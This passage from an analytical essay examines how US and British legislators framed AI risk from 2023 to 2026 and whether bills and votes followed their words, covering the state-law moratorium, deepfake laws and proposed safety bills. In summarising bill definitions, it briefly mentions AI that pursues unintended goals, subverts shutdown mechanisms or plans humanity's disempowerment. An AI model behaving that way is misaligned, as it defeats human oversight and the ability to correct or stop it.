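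### Shared causes and local ones

The British government's language changed in roughly the same way as Washington's. Both talked about safety in 2023, turned to growth or winning in 2025, and faced renewed talk of losing control in 2026. But Britain had no national election due until 2029, and it has no super PACs because it limits campaign spending. An approaching election and super PACs may have made the change in Congress larger, faster or more partisan, but a government can evidently make a similar change without them.

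One weakness of this reasoning is that the countries aren't independent of each other. British officials read American news and talk to American executives. Burnham spoke to Anthropic's Dario Amodei two days before his warning, and he borrowed the word "guardrails" from Trump. Similar language in London and Washington could therefore still have a cause that began in Washington. Peers were asking about superintelligence in January, well before the surge in Congress, so they weren't copying it. But they may have been responding to the same American companies and to advocates active in both countries.

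Shared news also leaves much unexplained. In Chueri and Törnberg's data, parliamentarians in Spain, Chile, Belgium and Italy were among the most likely to call AI a threat to work, while those in the United States, Canada, Taiwan and Germany leaned strongly toward calling it an opportunity. This may be partly because different parties hold seats. Spain, Chile and Belgium have radical-left parties in parliament, and the United States doesn't. Researchers could apply Kitagawa's formula to party families to find out how much of the gap between, say, Spain and the United States comes from having different parties. If most of it does, legislators in one country could hear the same news as those in a neighboring country and still sound more alarmed, because voters had elected more people inclined to worry.

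## Do bills and votes follow the changed words?

By December 2026, members of Congress had written several detailed bills to prevent an AI catastrophe, but Congress had passed none of them. Some members who warned of the danger in September may have only wanted to be seen doing so, while others may have wanted a law but lacked the votes or the power to get one.

In *Congress: The Electoral Connection* (1974), the political scientist David Mayhew gave voters a reason to take the first possibility seriously. He argued that members who cared only about reelection would spend their time advertising themselves, claiming credit and taking positions. Taking a position is easier than claiming credit, because a member only has to say something voters like, rather than convince them that something good happened and that he, one of 535 members, caused it. Mayhew's theory predicts plenty of announcements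 and bills, but less of the work of assembling a majority. It applies to votes too, because a member can vote for the popular side of a question that is already settled.

Both sincere and insincere members give speeches and introduce bills. Political sacrifices, such as giving up a favorite provision, signing a rival's bill or defying party leaders, are better evidence of commitment.

### Ninety-nine to one

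In the spring of 2025, the House passed President Trump's budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI. Under Ted Cruz's Senate version, states that regulated AI could lose federal funds. The moratorium's supporters used the competition frame. Cruz's committee titled its factsheet "Investing In AI and Beating China in the AI Race", according to Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*. Supporters also had a practical argument. A company sells the same model in every state, so the strictest state can end up setting the rules for all of them.

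Republican opponents mostly used the everyday-harm frame. The Markup (2025) reported that they warned of deepfakes and lost jobs and defended the rights of state governments. Defending those rights let conservatives oppose the moratorium without asking for new regulation. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator quoted by The Texas Tribune (2025), called the moratorium "federal overreach" and said it would stop Texas from enforcing its protections against AI-made child pornography.

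On Sunday, June 29, Cruz and Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee agreed to shorten the moratorium to five years and exempt state laws on children's online safety and on people's names, images and likenesses. But according to Axios (2025), the new text required states to prove that these laws didn't place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. The exemption might therefore have protected very little. Blackburn abandoned the deal the next day, saying it could let big technology companies "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives", as quoted in *Ted Cruz plan to punish states that regulate AI shot down*.

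She then joined the Republican Susan Collins and the Democrats Maria Cantwell and Ed Markey on an amendment to delete the provision. The Senate adopted the amendment 99 to 1 on July 1. Privacy Daily's *State Lawmakers Renew Bipartisan AI Effort After Moratorium Fails in Senate* (2025) notes that Thom Tillis cast the only vote against, so Cruz voted to remove his own proposal.

The 99 votes for the amendment are weak evidence of what senators believed, because most of them gave up nothing by voting for it. Republicans held 53 seats, and the amendment needed a simple majority. By Monday night at least four Republicans (Blackburn, Collins, Josh Hawley and Rand Paul) opposed the moratorium, so if every Democrat did too, it would lose by 51 to 49. The remaining Republicans could no longer save it, and a vote to keep it would have given their future opponents material for an advertisement about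 children and deepfakes.

Blackburn's actions matched her words. She gave up an agreement with her own party's committee chairman over the interests she had raised with Sam Altman two years earlier, when she was worried about songwriters. Tennessee's music industry also gave her an electoral reason to do so.

Republican leaders tried again later in 2025, when they considered overriding state AI laws through the annual defense bill. They dropped the idea, which John Thune called "controversial", according to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to stop states from regulating AI development, which it described as "an inherently interstate phenomenon". Biometric Update reports that the proposal would have left states free to enforce general laws that protect children and consumers and prevent fraud. Concerns about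 similar subjects had defeated the moratorium, so the everyday-harm frame probably did change what opponents of state AI laws asked for.

### Which risks reach law

The most complete study of what Congress has enacted on AI is *Exploring AI legislation in Congress with AGORA*, by ETO, a research group at Georgetown University. It covers 147 AI provisions that became law between January 2020 and March 2025. Most order studies, fund research or training, bring people together for advice, or direct an agency to write guidance. Very few place concrete requirements on AI systems.

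Security is the risk these provisions mention most often, followed by reliability and safety. "Safety" here often means something different from what senators meant in 2023. It covers a review of ways to protect against AI-enabled biological attacks, but also work to make sure military systems can operate without GPS. The researchers suggest that Congress may care more about using AI than about its dangers. Another explanation is that most of the provisions come from annual defense bills, which Congress nearly always passes. A member who is worried about AI and wants a law will describe the concern in military terms and attach it to one of those bills. The researchers also counted provisions rather than whole laws, so one long defense bill can supply dozens.

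Bills that never became law are closer to a record of what members wanted. Heonuk Ha of the University of Michigan studied 204 AI bills from the 117th and 118th Congresses (2021 through 2024). He found a boom in AI legislation, with clusters on innovation, security, data governance and healthcare, according to Niskanen Center's *Making AI policy* (2025). Democrats were more active than Republicans and more positive about promoting AI. That seems inconsistent with their language in 2026, but a Democrat held the White House throughout, and a bill that funds research will sound positive even if its sponsor is worried about AI.

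On the same podcast, Chinnu Parinandi of the University of Colorado said he and his coauthors had read 181 state bills from 2018 to 2022. They classed a bill as consumer protection if it mentioned safeguarding the public or equality of opportunity. Democrats were more interested in passing those bills, while both parties passed bills to attract investment. When the host asked about talk of extinction and mass unemployment, Parinandi said legislators were treating AI as "a fairly normal policy problem".

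The everyday-harm frame has produced the clearest restriction. In May 2025 Trump signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, sponsored by Cruz and Representative Maria Elvira Salazar, which makes it a crime to publish sexual images of people without their consent and gives platforms 48 hours to remove them. The *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), a selective list kept by the law firm Steptoe, showed no other enacted law as of August 2026. By then the House had passed a package on children's online safety that included rules for chatbots, and the Senate had passed a bill to let victims of sexual deepfakes sue. The tracker lists at least ten bills about chatbots and children, but only a handful about catastrophe.

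A law against deepfakes protects identifiable victims, offers a simple remedy, and bans conduct that hardly anyone will defend. Legislators who vote for a bill about losing control of AI would be restricting a profitable industry to prevent something that most of them have never seen.

### What the alarmed members proposed

| Proposal | Main frame | What it would do | Status in early December 2026 |
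|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley and Blumenthal's evaluation bill | Loss of control, alongside misuse, jobs and civil liberties | Make developers of the largest models join an Energy Department testing program | No floor vote; sponsors asked for one in September |
| Obernolte and Trahan's FRONTIER Act | Catastrophic risk in general | Require safety plans and outside checks; let the commerce secretary suspend a model | Trahan has revised it without Obernolte as a formal sponsor |
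| Lieu and Moran's AI Kill Switch Act | Loss of control | Make companies able to shut models down, and let the government order it | Introduced by August; still pending |
| Cruz, Klobuchar and Thune's draft | Misuse | Impose a duty to prevent harm; override state laws | Talks stalled in September |
| Sanders and Casar's ban | Loss of control | Ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI | Unveiled on September 23; no vote |

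Hawley and Richard Blumenthal's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act applies to systems trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers would have to hand over code, training data and model weights on request, or pay at least $1 million a day. The bill's detailed definition of loss of control includes an AI that pursues unintended goals or subverts a shutdown mechanism. It also calls for options to manage superintelligence, "including potential nationalization". But it bans deployment only by companies that withhold information or refuse to take part, so a company whose model did badly in the tests could still release it.

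Hawley introduced this bill in September 2025, a year before he wrote publicly about models "going rogue". His office's press release, *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), stressed national security, civil liberties and labor instead. Aides or outside groups may have written the bill's definitions. Still, the bill suggests that the break-ins of 2026 gave Hawley a reason to stress a danger his bill already covered.

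Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar's ban defines superintelligence much more broadly than the Hawley and Blumenthal bill does. Under the Hawley and Blumenthal bill, a system must meet all three conditions: it can operate autonomously for long periods, match humans at most tasks, and modify itself in ways that could escape control. According to Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a system need only be able to "match or exceed" people across a broad range of tasks, or be capable enough to plan humanity's disempowerment. A critic could argue that some existing models already meet the first test. People who violate the ban would face up to 20 years in prison.

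The ban comes closest to what Mayhew described, because it takes a clear position and has little chance of passing. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considered it unlikely to pass and noted that possible presidential candidates were rushing to release their own AI plans. Even the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group that shares the sponsors' fears, wanted "a more measured approach", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). But Sanders had given the same warning for months, and even if the bill can't pass this year, it may move the debate toward legislation that could.

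The Senate talks involved more powerful lawmakers, because Thune controls the floor and Cruz chairs the Commerce Committee. Their draft would have let the commerce secretary ask companies to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). It would also have let Washington block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). On September 10, people close to the talks hoped to see a bill within a week. By September 29, Cruz had told Everett and Gold, in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026), that he was "frustrated" that any committee vote would have to wait until after the election.

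### Who signed on?

Members can cosponsor a bill without a leader's permission, so cosponsorship is a fairer test than votes of whether they act on what they say. No other Republican has cosponsored Hawley's evaluation bill, which is the best evidence that some of the alarm his colleagues voiced in September was position-taking. It isn't conclusive, since a senator can fear AI and still dislike this remedy.

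Many worried members promoted their own ideas instead. Ro Khanna had a five-step plan, and Elissa Slotkin wanted a joint committee modeled on the one that oversaw atomic energy from 1946. House members also formed two new caucuses. This fits Mayhew's account of Congress, because members get more attention for proposing a plan than for being the fortieth name on someone else's. Members who are new to a subject may also disagree about what would work.

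Some officials did follow their words with bills. In May, Bob Latta's office published the House letter about Mythos, and Jim Banks wrote his own letter the same day. By August, they were sponsoring a bill with Democrats George Whitesides and Adam Schiff. The bill would protect AI companies from antitrust law when they share warnings or agree to delay a dangerous model. Valerie Foushee, who wrote to companies about chatbots and suicides, sponsored two bills on chatbots. Besides his kill switch bill with Lieu, Nathaniel Moran wrote one on reporting AI incidents and helped found a caucus on AI safety.

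### Why a stalled bill doesn't prove insincerity

Most members can't bring a bill to a vote. Speaker Mike Johnson decided the House would not act before its six-week recess, and most Senate legislation needs 60 votes. John Barrasso, the Senate's second-ranking Republican, told Roll Call he didn't see a solution "to the point that it's going to have a vote".

Committees can stop a bill earlier. The Senate sent Hawley and Blumenthal's bill to Cruz's committee on the day they introduced it, and LegisLetter's *S. 2938* still showed that referral as its latest action in June 2026. In 2024, before Cruz was chairman, he and a few other Republicans kept several bipartisan AI bills out of must-pass legislation, according to Axios (2024). One would have given the government's AI Safety Institute a basis in law. In 2026, IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, reported that Cruz was considering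 a committee vote on AI bills for July 29 but probably needed the administration's approval first.

Preemption can also lead worried members to oppose a safety bill. A senator who fears AI should vote no if she thinks a federal draft would replace California's rules with weaker ones. Someone who counted votes without reading the bill would record her as less concerned than a colleague who supported it. In September a coalition that included Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) asked senators for binding federal standards that states could exceed, and warned them not to trade strong state laws for weaker federal ones. Cantwell took much the same view.

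The FRONTIER Act's history illustrates the difficulty. A June draft by Reps. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call (2026). Trahan's office (2026) said these included a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data. The override put off some Democrats and safety advocates. Trahan's December version leaves stronger state laws alone, but Obernolte, the Republican, has not formally signed on. The two are still talking.

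Two other bills from that week go further. Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a draft by two Democrats and the Utah Republican Celeste Maloy, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let them limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of it would take effect only after 18 months. Neither bill would override stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". The three bills have only one Republican sponsor among them, so the shift may be mainly in what Democrats ask for after winning an election.

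These obstacles are a better excuse for ordinary members than for Thune and Cruz, who could schedule votes but still needed Democrats to reach 60. They will be a weaker excuse for Democrats from January 2027, when the party controls both chambers, though Republicans will still be able to block most bills in the Senate and Trump can veto them. Thomas Massie, a departing Kentucky Republican, doubts that members will try, because the industry helps fund their campaigns. "I don't think Congress will ever bite the hand that feeds it," he wrote, as quoted by Newsweek. Democrats will be able to prove him wrong by passing a bill in the House, where they will need only a simple majority and no Republican votes.
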